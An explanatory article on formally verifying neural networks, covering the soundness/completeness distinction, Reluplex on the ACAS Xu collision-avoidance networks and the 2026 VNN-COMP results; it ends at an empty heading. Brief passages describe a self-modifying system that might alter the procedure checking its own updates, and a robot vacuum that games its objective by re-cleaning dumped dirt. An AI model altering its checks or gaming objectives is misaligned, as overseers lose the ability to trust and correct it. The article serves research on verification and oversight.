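# Judging formal verification of learning systems by completeness, soundness, performance and maintainability

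## What is proved about a learning system, and how the proof is judged

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a hardware or software system satisfies a precisely stated property. It has long been used in industry. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes its use on aircraft software, where a tool called Astrée checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors. People write that code, and it changes only when they edit it. A learning system's behaviour comes from training on data, and further training, or the system itself, may change that behaviour after the proof is finished. Completeness, soundness, performance and maintainability are four criteria for judging a proof under these conditions.

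### Testing and proving

Testing runs a system on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the desired ones. It can prove that the system makes errors, but not that it is correct on untested inputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that a neural network's input space is effectively infinite, and that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on new inputs or under attack.

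If each pixel in a 28-by-28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit may become slightly darker, become slightly lighter or stay the same, there are 3^784 versions of the picture, about 10^374. To a person, they all show the same digit. Testing a million versions every second for a century would cover only about 3 × 10^15 of them.

Verification proves a statement about the whole set instead of testing a sample of it. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that this requires an in-depth understanding of the system and usually a bigger budget than testing.

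### The problem in symbols

Mathematically, a neural network is a function f. It takes a list of numbers (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, so layer i computes z_i = σ(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i). The most common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights and constants, of which there may be millions. Once training stops, f is fixed, so one can prove theorems about it.

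Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the theorem to prove in one line:

for every x in C, h(x) > 0

Here C is a set of inputs, and h(x) is a number computed from the network's output f(x), where a positive value means good behaviour. A single x in C with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample, which disproves the claim that h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

The usual example is local robustness. An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. For a picture x₀ with correct label y, let C be the set of pictures in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than a small amount ε. Let h(x) be the score for y minus the highest score among the other classes. If h is positive throughout C, no disturbance of that size can change the classifier's answer, whether it comes from a dirty lens or an attacker. A proof of this applies only to the chosen picture,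 ε and set of weights.

A verifier is a program that takes such a problem and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A small example shows how "unknown" can arise. Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden units a and b that both compute ReLU(x), and the output a − b + 1. Let C be the numbers from 0 to 2. Since a and b are always equal, the output is always 1, and the property "the output is positive" holds. Now suppose the verifier uses bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, ranges that are certain to contain the network's values. It computes that a and b each lie between 0 and 2, so the output lies between −1 and 3. These bounds are correct, but they ignore the fact that a and b are equal. Because the output range includes negative numbers, the verifier returns "unknown". If it splits C into three equal pieces and repeats the calculation on each, the lower bound rises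 to 1/3, which proves the property. Branch and bound does this kind of splitting systematically.

### The four criteria

A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. The bound propagation above is sound because its ranges may be too wide but never too narrow. Researchers test soundness by looking for inputs that break a property the verifier has reported as proved, and one such input is enough to show that the verifier is unsound. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement on every formal method. They add that a tool may be sound only for an idealised version of the program, such as one that uses exact real numbers where the hardware rounds, and that its makers must then state this restriction.

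A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. Bound propagation alone can fail to prove a true property of a network with only two hidden units. Completeness in this strict sense is established by a theorem about the algorithm, while the practical measure is the share of true properties on which the verifier ends with "unknown". Rice's theorem implies that no tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is correct. Tools must therefore give up full automation, generality or completeness, as Urban and Miné explain. ReLU networks are a narrow enough class that complete verifiers for them exist, but the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network.

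Performance is therefore a separate criterion: how many problems a verifier settles, and of what size, within a given time and on given hardware. The field measures it at a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition. Each problem consists of a property, a network and a time limit. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

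Maintainability comes from software engineering. One definition, from the international standard ISO/IEC 25010 and cited in *A Systematic Literature Review of Soft Computing Techniques for Software Maintainability Prediction* (2022), is how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product to improve it, correct it, or adapt it to a new environment or new requirements. For a proof, maintainability is how little work it takes to keep the property established after the system, the property or the environment changes. One can measure this by the hours of human labour, the computing time of the second verification relative to the first, or the share of the old proof that survives. Proofs about ordinary software can be fragile. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, describes how an update to a standard library can make proofs fail in code nobody has changed.

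### Why soundness or completeness alone is worth little

Consider a verifier that answers "unknown" to everything. It never says "holds" of a property that fails, so it is perfectly sound. A second verifier answers "holds" to everything. It misses no property that holds, so it is complete, at least if a bare answer counts as a proof. Neither has looked at the network. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer makes the same point about banks: one that rejects every card payment lets no fraud through. (Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, is writing about tools that analyse programs, but the logic carries over.)

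The competition's scoring is meant to penalise both. The verifier that always answers "unknown" scores zero. The one that always answers "holds" gains 10 points for each true property and loses 150 for each false one, so it breaks even when one problem in sixteen is a violation and scores above zero when violations are rarer. In practice the penalty is somewhat weaker, because the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues accept "violated" only from a tool that produces a valid counterexample, so a false "holds" loses no points unless someone finds an input that refutes it. On the hardest problems, where no verifier has a proof and no search has found a counterexample, there may be nothing to check a single tool's claim of success against.

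Meyer holds that if a tool must sacrifice soundness or completeness, it should sacrifice completeness, because a false alarm does less damage than a missed error. But programmers soon abandon a tool when false warnings make the useful ones hard to find, so in practice it has to be nearly complete as well.

### The same words with other meanings

Some authors use these terms differently, so a reader can take a term to mean the opposite of what was intended. *FAME* (2026), on explanations of neural networks, describes soundness as "no false positives". That works if a "positive" is a certified property. If the tool looks for violations, a false positive is a false alarm, and having none is completeness. Meyer gives the example of a tool that wrongly marks code as dead (unreachable). This error is incompleteness in a style checker, which only warns the programmer, but unsoundness in a compiler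 that deletes dead code.

Definitions of completeness and soundness also vary in smaller ways. Liu and colleagues first call an algorithm complete if it reports "holds" whenever the property holds, and later also require that it never return "unknown" or report a violation that does not exist. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines completeness as producing a proof or a counterexample in finite time, and applies soundness to counterexamples as well as proofs.

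The most serious confusion is between a complete verifier and a complete specification. A specification states precisely what the system must do, and it is complete if it leaves out nothing that matters. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that returns the largest number in an array. Its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, so returning 100 for the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 would satisfy it. The actual program is correct and its proof is valid, but the specification doesn't establish that the result is in the array, which another program may rely on. In the extreme case, a specification requires nothing and every program satisfies it.

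Huang and colleagues call such a specification sound but incomplete, because it allows everything the program does and also things the program never does. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that picks a shortest list from a collection, with a specification that doesn't require the result to belong to the collection. *VerusEval* calls this specification, which has the same omission, complete but unsound. Only Huang and colleagues' usage fits the definition given here.

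Omissions of this kind may be common when language models write the specifications. Wang and colleagues studied 13,716 machine-generated programs, each with its own specification and proof, for 762 tasks. Of those that the verifier accepted, only 42.3% drew no flag from three further checks: one for empty specifications, one against test cases and one against a reference specification. The flagged programs may not all be defective, because the third check can raise a flag merely because a proof attempt failed, and some reference specifications may themselves be wrong. When the researchers screened the references and reviewed 61 suspicious ones, they found likely defects in 36.

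Even a complete verifier cannot correct a wrong specification. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) argue in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that the specification itself cannot be verified, because nobody has a separate formal statement of what is desirable to check it against. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt again. Proofs of local robustness around a thousand test pictures do not cover pictures far from all of them, and if someone gave x₀ the wrong label, the proof establishes that the network gives the same wrong label to every picture in the region around x₀.

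### Three kinds of change

So far, we have assumed that the network's weights are fixed. Suppose that further training changes one weight in the toy network, so that the output becomes a − 1.6b + 1. At x = 2 the output is now −0.2, and the property fails. The old proof is still correct, but it applies only to the earlier network, which is no longer in use.

How serious this is depends on who makes the change and when. The mildest case is retraining by engineers, who have both the old and new versions and can delay the release until a verifier has run again. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a February 2026 systematic review by Newcomb and Ochoa, describes such a scheme for vehicles. Engineers retrain a model on newly collected data and send several candidate versions to the car over the air. The candidates run alongside the active model while monitors check all the models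 against safety properties, and a candidate that is found to be safer or more robust replaces the active model. The main issue here is the effort of checking each new version, which falls under maintainability.

A system that learns during operation has no such pause. Its weights can change between one action and the next, so a verifier that needs an hour is too slow. Designers can instead prove something about a part that does not learn. Newcomb and Ochoa cite a project in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, that put a guard between the learner and its environment. Whenever the learner proposes an unsafe action, the guard replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one. The safety proof depends on the guard and a model of the environment, not on what the learner has learned.

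A system modifies itself when it changes its own code, weights, prompts or tools. The system under examination then proposes the changes, and it may be able to alter the procedure that checks them. If it must also prove that its successor is trustworthy, it runs into self-reference, because the successor may reason in the same way it does. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models each update as a transformation of a program, which an automatic procedure called a gate must accept or reject. The gate is sound if it accepts no bad update and complete if it rejects no real improvement.

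### An old item on the research agenda

The priorities paper by Russell and colleagues, which grew out of a 2015 conference and served as the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, already raised these issues. It separates verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). It notes that engineers can judge ordinary software against a machine whose workings they know and which does not change, whereas AI systems act in environments that their designers only partly know. Designers use learning to make up for this missing knowledge, but learning makes verification harder. One of the long-term problems the paper lists is how to verify a system that can rewrite or improve itself, perhaps repeatedly.

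Two years later Richard Mallah expanded the list in *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a document from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose president was Tegmark, written as input for a 2017 conference of the institute. The document has a separate heading for verifying recursive self-improvement. It also describes an underexplored challenge in verifying machine learning components, which is that a verifier has to account for both the learned model and "future changes to the learner as new data arrives".

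Most work published since then has had a different focus. Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that apply formal methods to machine learning in safety-critical settings. The networks were small or medium-sized, and nearly all the studies applied formal methods only after training. The reviewers name two exceptions.

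## Completeness in the exact verification of a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises its own aircraft (the "ownship") how to respond to another aircraft nearby (the "intruder"). The advisory is either "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The designers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes as too large for older aircraft electronics. Engineers then trained neural networks to approximate the table in about 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified an early prototype of these networks, and researchers have tested verifiers on that prototype ever since.

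The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

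Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. To go beyond testing, Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties to prove, including these:

- Property 1: if the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the ownship, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.
- Property 3: if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and both aircraft are flying fast towards each other, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
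- Property 7: if the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn.
- Property 8: if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network advises either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict".

Each network contains 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. For a given network input, each ReLU is either active, passing on its own input unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. Fixing the states of all 300 reduces the network to a linear function, whose properties are easy to check. But different inputs put the ReLUs in different states, and there are 2^300 possible combinations, about 2 × 10^90.

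### An incomplete method and a complete one

A network with two ReLUs shows the difference. Let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and let the property be "y is at most 1.5". Since y is the absolute value of x, it never exceeds 1, and the property holds.

Interval bounds, the simplest form of bound propagation, place ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too weak to prove the property, so the method returns "unknown". Giving this incomplete method more time would not help, because the calculation is already finished.

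Both ReLUs change state at x = 0, so we can split the problem there into two cases. If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property is proved.

A verifier can keep splitting in this way until every ReLU has a known state in every case. Each case is then a linear problem, which the verifier can solve exactly. Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks because a network has finitely many ReLUs, so the process must end in a proof or a counterexample.

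### How Reluplex works

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, is complete in this sense but tries to avoid splitting. Its name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. It searches for a counterexample as follows:

1. Write down what a counterexample would have to satisfy. For property 3, this is an input in the stated region for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The weighted sums in each layer become linear equations. Each ReLU becomes a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output.
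2. Ignore the link between the two variables in each pair and run the simplex method on the linear constraints. If even these have no solution, there is no counterexample and the property holds.
3. If there is a solution, look for a pair that violates the ReLU rule, such as an input of 0 with an output of 0.5. Change one of the two values to fit the other, then use the simplex method to repair any linear constraint that this breaks.
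4. If the same pair needs repair repeatedly (the researchers set the limit at five times), split the problem into one case where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. The property holds if every case turns out to be impossible.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the two-ReLU network above, taking x between 0 and 1 and asking whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, which is too small for y, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5. Since y is the sum of the two units' outputs, one output must also rise, and Reluplex sets the first to 0.5. The first unit now has input 0 and output 0.5, which violates the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises its input to 0.5. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5 too. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, so its output of 0 is still correct. Every constraint now holds, and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting.

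Reluplex also tightens the bounds on the variables during the search. If the bounds rule out a negative input to a ReLU, that ReLU must be active and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

### What it found in 2017

Earlier tools designed for neural networks had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems involving two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two solvers solved none of the problems, and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each.

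The ten properties were much harder. Each applies to a particular set of networks, which makes 171 combinations of property and network. Reluplex reported that the property held in 130 of them and failed in 36. It ran out of time on the other 5, which were four networks for property 1 and the single test of property 7. The 41 completed proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours altogether, and property 6 took 50 hours on a single network.

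Of the 36 reported violations, 35 concerned property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The fault lay in the property, because the researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable given the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

The remaining violation, of property 8, was a real fault. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advisory differs from the table's. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the researchers said retraining would address it.

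### Why splitting can double the work

Each split replaces one problem with two, so if the bounds never settle a ReLU early, 10 ReLUs lead to 1,024 cases and 20 lead to about a million. In practice, a property that covers a larger region leads to more cases because it leaves more ReLUs undecided. Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness around a few inputs. For one of these, the proof took 6 seconds when each input value could vary by 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1.

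Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so a better algorithm is unlikely to remove this growth altogether. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

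Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, give a proof in two parts. They first show that the problem is in NP. A proposed solution lists the state of each ReLU. Once the states are known, only linear constraints remain, and these can be solved quickly.

The second part shows that networks can encode a problem already known to be NP-complete, called 3-SAT. It asks whether one can choose "true" or "false" for each variable so as to satisfy a formula such as (A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D). Each bracket contains three terms, and at least one of them must be true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it needs only a few building blocks:

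- "Not A" is 1 − a.
- A bracket is 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its three terms. This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
- The sum of the brackets equals the number of brackets exactly when the formula is satisfied.
- An input could also be a fraction such as 0.4. To exclude fractions, the network computes ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½ for each input, which is 0 only when a is 0 or 1, and a counterexample must make all of these 0.

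The network then has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so a fast complete verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly. Katz and colleagues had published an earlier version of this argument, but the part meant to exclude fractions accepted every number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange found the mistake and supplied the last building block above.

The result holds even for small or simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove it for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks four units wide. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Without them the problem reduces to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network.

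Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but proving that a property holds means ruling out every possible counterexample. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this is coNP-hard even for two-layer networks (coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs). No known general method always gives a short proof that a property holds.

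All of this concerns the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks turned out to be much easier to verify than 2^300 cases would suggest. On property 8, for example, Reluplex never nested more than 69 splits.

### Completeness under a time limit

A complete verifier will eventually finish, but its users have to stop it at some point. If they stop it before it finishes, it returns "unknown", just as interval bounds do on the two-ReLU network, and it has usually taken far longer. Its completeness has not helped them on that problem. A timeout is not even weak evidence that the property holds. Reluplex timed out on property 7 in 2017, and that property turned out to be false.

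The practical measure is therefore the share of true properties proved within the time limit, which can be calculated only if we know which properties are true. This is now known for ACAS Xu. The 2026 neural network verification competition checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers settled all of them, finding that 139 properties hold and 47 fail. The other ten verifiers proved between 54 and all 139 of the true properties.

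By this measure, Reluplex did well in 2017. Of the 171 combinations it tried, 135 hold according to the 2026 results, and it proved 130 of them, or 96%. The two sets of results disagree only on property 2. Reluplex reported violations on 35 of 36 networks, but several verifiers in 2026 proved the property on two of the 36, so one of the reported violations was probably false. Rounding may be the reason, since Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic and its developers said they could not guarantee soundness with it.

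The change in speed is much larger. The table compares Reluplex with PyRAT, one of the three verifiers that settled everything. PyRAT ran on a machine with a modern graphics processor, so better hardware accounts for part of the difference.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds on 41 networks (about 110 hours in total), 4 timeouts | holds on all 45 networks, under 3 seconds each |
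| 6 | holds, 50 hours | holds, 10 seconds |
| 7 | timeout | fails, under 2 seconds |
| 8 | fails, 11 hours | fails, under 2 seconds |
| 9 | holds, 28 hours | holds, 2 seconds |

Much of the improvement comes from bounding each ReLU by straight lines instead of fixed numbers, as today's leading verifiers do. In the two-ReLU example, when x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x, so y is at most 1. This proves the property without splitting, because the lines preserve the two units' shared dependence on x.

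Linear bounds are still incomplete, since the line lies above the ReLU everywhere except at its two ends, and these gaps can add up from layer to layer. Verifiers therefore combine linear bounds with branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, starting with the whole input region. It takes a case from the list and computes bounds for it. If the bounds prove the property there, the verifier closes the case. If it finds an input that breaks the property, the search ends. Otherwise it splits the case in two, either by the state of one ReLU or by dividing the range of an input, and puts both parts back on the list. Graphics processors speed this up because they can compute bounds for many cases at once.

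Success on ACAS Xu does not guarantee success elsewhere. The competition also included 100 random 3-SAT formulas, turned into networks in much the way described above, so that the organisers knew the answers in advance. The property was true for 50 of them, and the verifier nnenum, which had proved all 139 true ACAS Xu properties, proved only 3 of those. Even the competition's winner runs out of time on some problems with larger networks. Given 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 local robustness problems on six image classifiers, it timed out on 2,994, including 14% of the problems for one classifier. Nobody knows how many of those properties are true, so we can't calculate exactly what share of the true ones it proves.

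### Correct advisories and safe aircraft

Even if a verifier proved all ten properties, the aircraft could still collide, because each property covers a single advisory, while a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them.

Property 3, for example, covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second from meeting. Even a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The network correctly avoids advising "clear of conflict", but by then it is too late for a turn to help, so the aircraft's safety depends on earlier advisories.

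Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They assumed conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a near-collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

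Bak and Tran's method works backwards from the near-collisions. It divides them into about 1.27 million small sets and calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on. At each step it keeps only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory assumed for that step. To make this check possible, they round the networks' inputs to a grid, so they need to run a network only once per grid cell and never have to analyse its ReLUs. If the path leads back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, an encounter can start normally and end in a near-collision. They then replay that encounter without the rounding.

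The search usually found such an encounter in less than a minute, and the unrounded networks also failed in that encounter. In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system's turn instruction sent it back into that path.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. For an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved that the system with rounded inputs has no near-collisions. Their method is complete in an unusual sense, because as the grid gets finer, it must eventually either prove the rounded system safe or find a near-collision in the original one. It never proves the original system safe, so anyone relying on the proof has to build the rounding into the aircraft. At 964 feet per second, just below the range they proved safe, the original system has a near-collision.

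Simulation would probably have missed that near-collision. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking, as in this case. They found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch, and none with an ownship faster than 343 feet per second.

A yearly competition tests tools that verify a network together with the system it controls. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which four tools worked on 12 problems. One problem involves a related collision-avoidance system that uses nine networks of 100 ReLUs each to tell aircraft to climb or descend. Many of the problems start from a narrow range of conditions and cover only a short time. In one, a simulated car starts from a position known to within 0.05 units in each direction and has 10 seconds to reach its target. By contrast,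 a proof for ACAS Xu has to cover every angle of approach and every permitted speed, in encounters that can last more than two minutes. If engineers cannot produce such a proof, they can add a monitor that overrides unsafe advisories.

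## Performance in the 2026 neural network verification competition

Three verifiers solved every ACAS Xu problem in 2026, so that benchmark no longer distinguishes the best tools from one another. Researchers compare tools on a wider range of networks at VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 benchmarks in the regular track, and some also competed on six in an extended track.

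### Rules and scoring

The competition's name for a single problem, with its network, property and time limit, is an instance. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier and 100 pictures around which to check local robustness. The time limits within a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, so its proposer can choose six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. (The figures that Ladner and colleagues give put two benchmarks over the cap, at 11.5 and 15 hours.)

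The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three machine types of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have fewer processors and a graphics card. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the machine with the larger card, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. A tool that needs one second gets the same points as one that uses the whole time limit.

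A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers scale the totals on each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion. A tool with a negative total scores 0. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 instances. Tool A answers 16 correctly and leaves 4 open, for 160 points. Tool B answers 18 correctly and 1 wrongly, for 180 − 150 = 30 points. Tool C answers 8 correctly, for 80 points. After scaling, A scores 100, C scores 50 and B scores 19, although B gave the most correct answers.

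Scaling also gives every benchmark equal weight, whatever its size. The smallest benchmark in the regular track has 12 instances, each worth about 8 points in the final score, while the largest has 1,080, each worth less than 0.1. This is partly why the tool Bright, which entered only 11 benchmarks, finished behind NNV and CORA although it solved more instances than either.

### Results

The regular track had 3,373 instances, and the highest possible score was 2,400.

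| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
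| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner was α,β-CROWN ("alpha-beta-crown"), from a team led from the University of Illinois. It solved 94% of the instances and also won the extended track, with the maximum score of 600. It had also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

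The last column counts both false answers and "violated" answers without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples. The results fit this explanation, since 661 of Agate's 955 incorrect results come from a single benchmark in which 662 properties are false. Agate's "violated" answers were probably correct for most of these properties but lacked valid counterexamples.

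### What the leading tools share

The best tools all compute linear bounds on graphics processors and combine them with branch and bound. The α and β in α,β-CROWN's name stand for two sets of numbers that the tool adjusts to tighten its bounds.

α,β-CROWN uses α values to set lower bounds on ReLUs. When x can be either positive or negative, ReLU(x) is at least αx for any α between 0 and 1, and the best α depends on the rest of the network. For example, if y = ReLU(x) − x/2 and x is between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 0. The lower bound on y is −x/2 with α = 0 and x/2 with α = 1, and both can be as low as −0.5. With α = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0. A large network has many ReLUs whose inputs can have either sign, and α,β-CROWN tunes their α values by gradient ascent, which is similar to the gradient descent used to train networks.

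After a split, each case covers only inputs for which a particular ReLU is active (or inactive). The β values let the same fast calculation account for this restriction.

SuperSimple's results give a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a minimal baseline. It searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds with adjustable slopes, and returns "unknown" if neither works. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. The gap in proofs is partly due to the proposers of some benchmarks removing the instances that basic linear bounds could prove.

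Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code to their instructions. It combines most of the techniques in the field, including a branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. Vibecheck had no incorrect results, whereas nnenum, an older tool they also entered, had 58 and finished eleventh. Vibecheck's result is remarkable for a program largely written by AI, but how strongly it supports the program's soundness depends on how well the competition detects false proofs.

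### How much the score can hide

The scoring relies heavily on other tools to refute a false "holds", as SobolBox's results show. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs for a violation, and may answer "holds" if it finds none. This is testing, and SobolBox's developer, Sarthak Das, acknowledges that such answers are unsound. The tool still received credit for 204 of them and full marks on two benchmarks, with two incorrect results in the whole competition.

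A verifier that always answers "holds" would have scored about 477 in total, ahead of SobolBox and Agate. It would have scored 100 on each of the four benchmarks, out of 24, where no tool found a counterexample. It would have scored 73 on a benchmark with one known violation among 60 instances, 4 on a benchmark with six among 100, and 0 on the rest.

ACT's result on the vision transformer benchmark is also hard to interpret. ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties of two small transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, but the proposers had already removed most instances for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. On a benchmark of ordinary image classifiers, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. Either ACT handles transformers unusually well or some of its answers are wrong, and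 the competition results can't show which. ACT's result still lowered the winner's score on the transformer benchmark from 100 to 61.5, because scores are relative to the best tool.

The teams also know the benchmarks in advance, because the networks and the types of property are public for weeks beforehand. The specific test instances are less predictable. According to its website, VNN-COMP asks proposers for a script that generates instances from a random seed, and Kaulen and colleagues say that teams fixed their tools' settings before seeing the final test sets. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT's do no tuning. A tuned tool will therefore probably do worse on a new network than its score suggests. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their goals for future editions.

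Tool teams also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the regular track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 24, one of them jointly with another university. These seven did not raise the winner's own score, since α,β-CROWN scored 100 on each of the other 17 and lost points only on its own. But they widened its lead over some rivals. PyRAT averaged 54 on the seven and 84 on the others, so the seven account for half of the winner's lead over it.

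Scores from different years are not comparable because the benchmarks and competitors change. For example, NeuralSAT fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026, although both competition reports list the same version of its code.

No benchmark measures how much work it takes to verify a network again after a change, such as weekly retraining. In the benchmark that comes closest, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University altered networks from earlier competitions to make them harder to verify without changing the function they compute, and gave the tools three times as long to verify them. The tools start from scratch on every instance, so a verifier gets no advantage from being able to reuse an earlier proof.

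### Counterexamples that are almost valid

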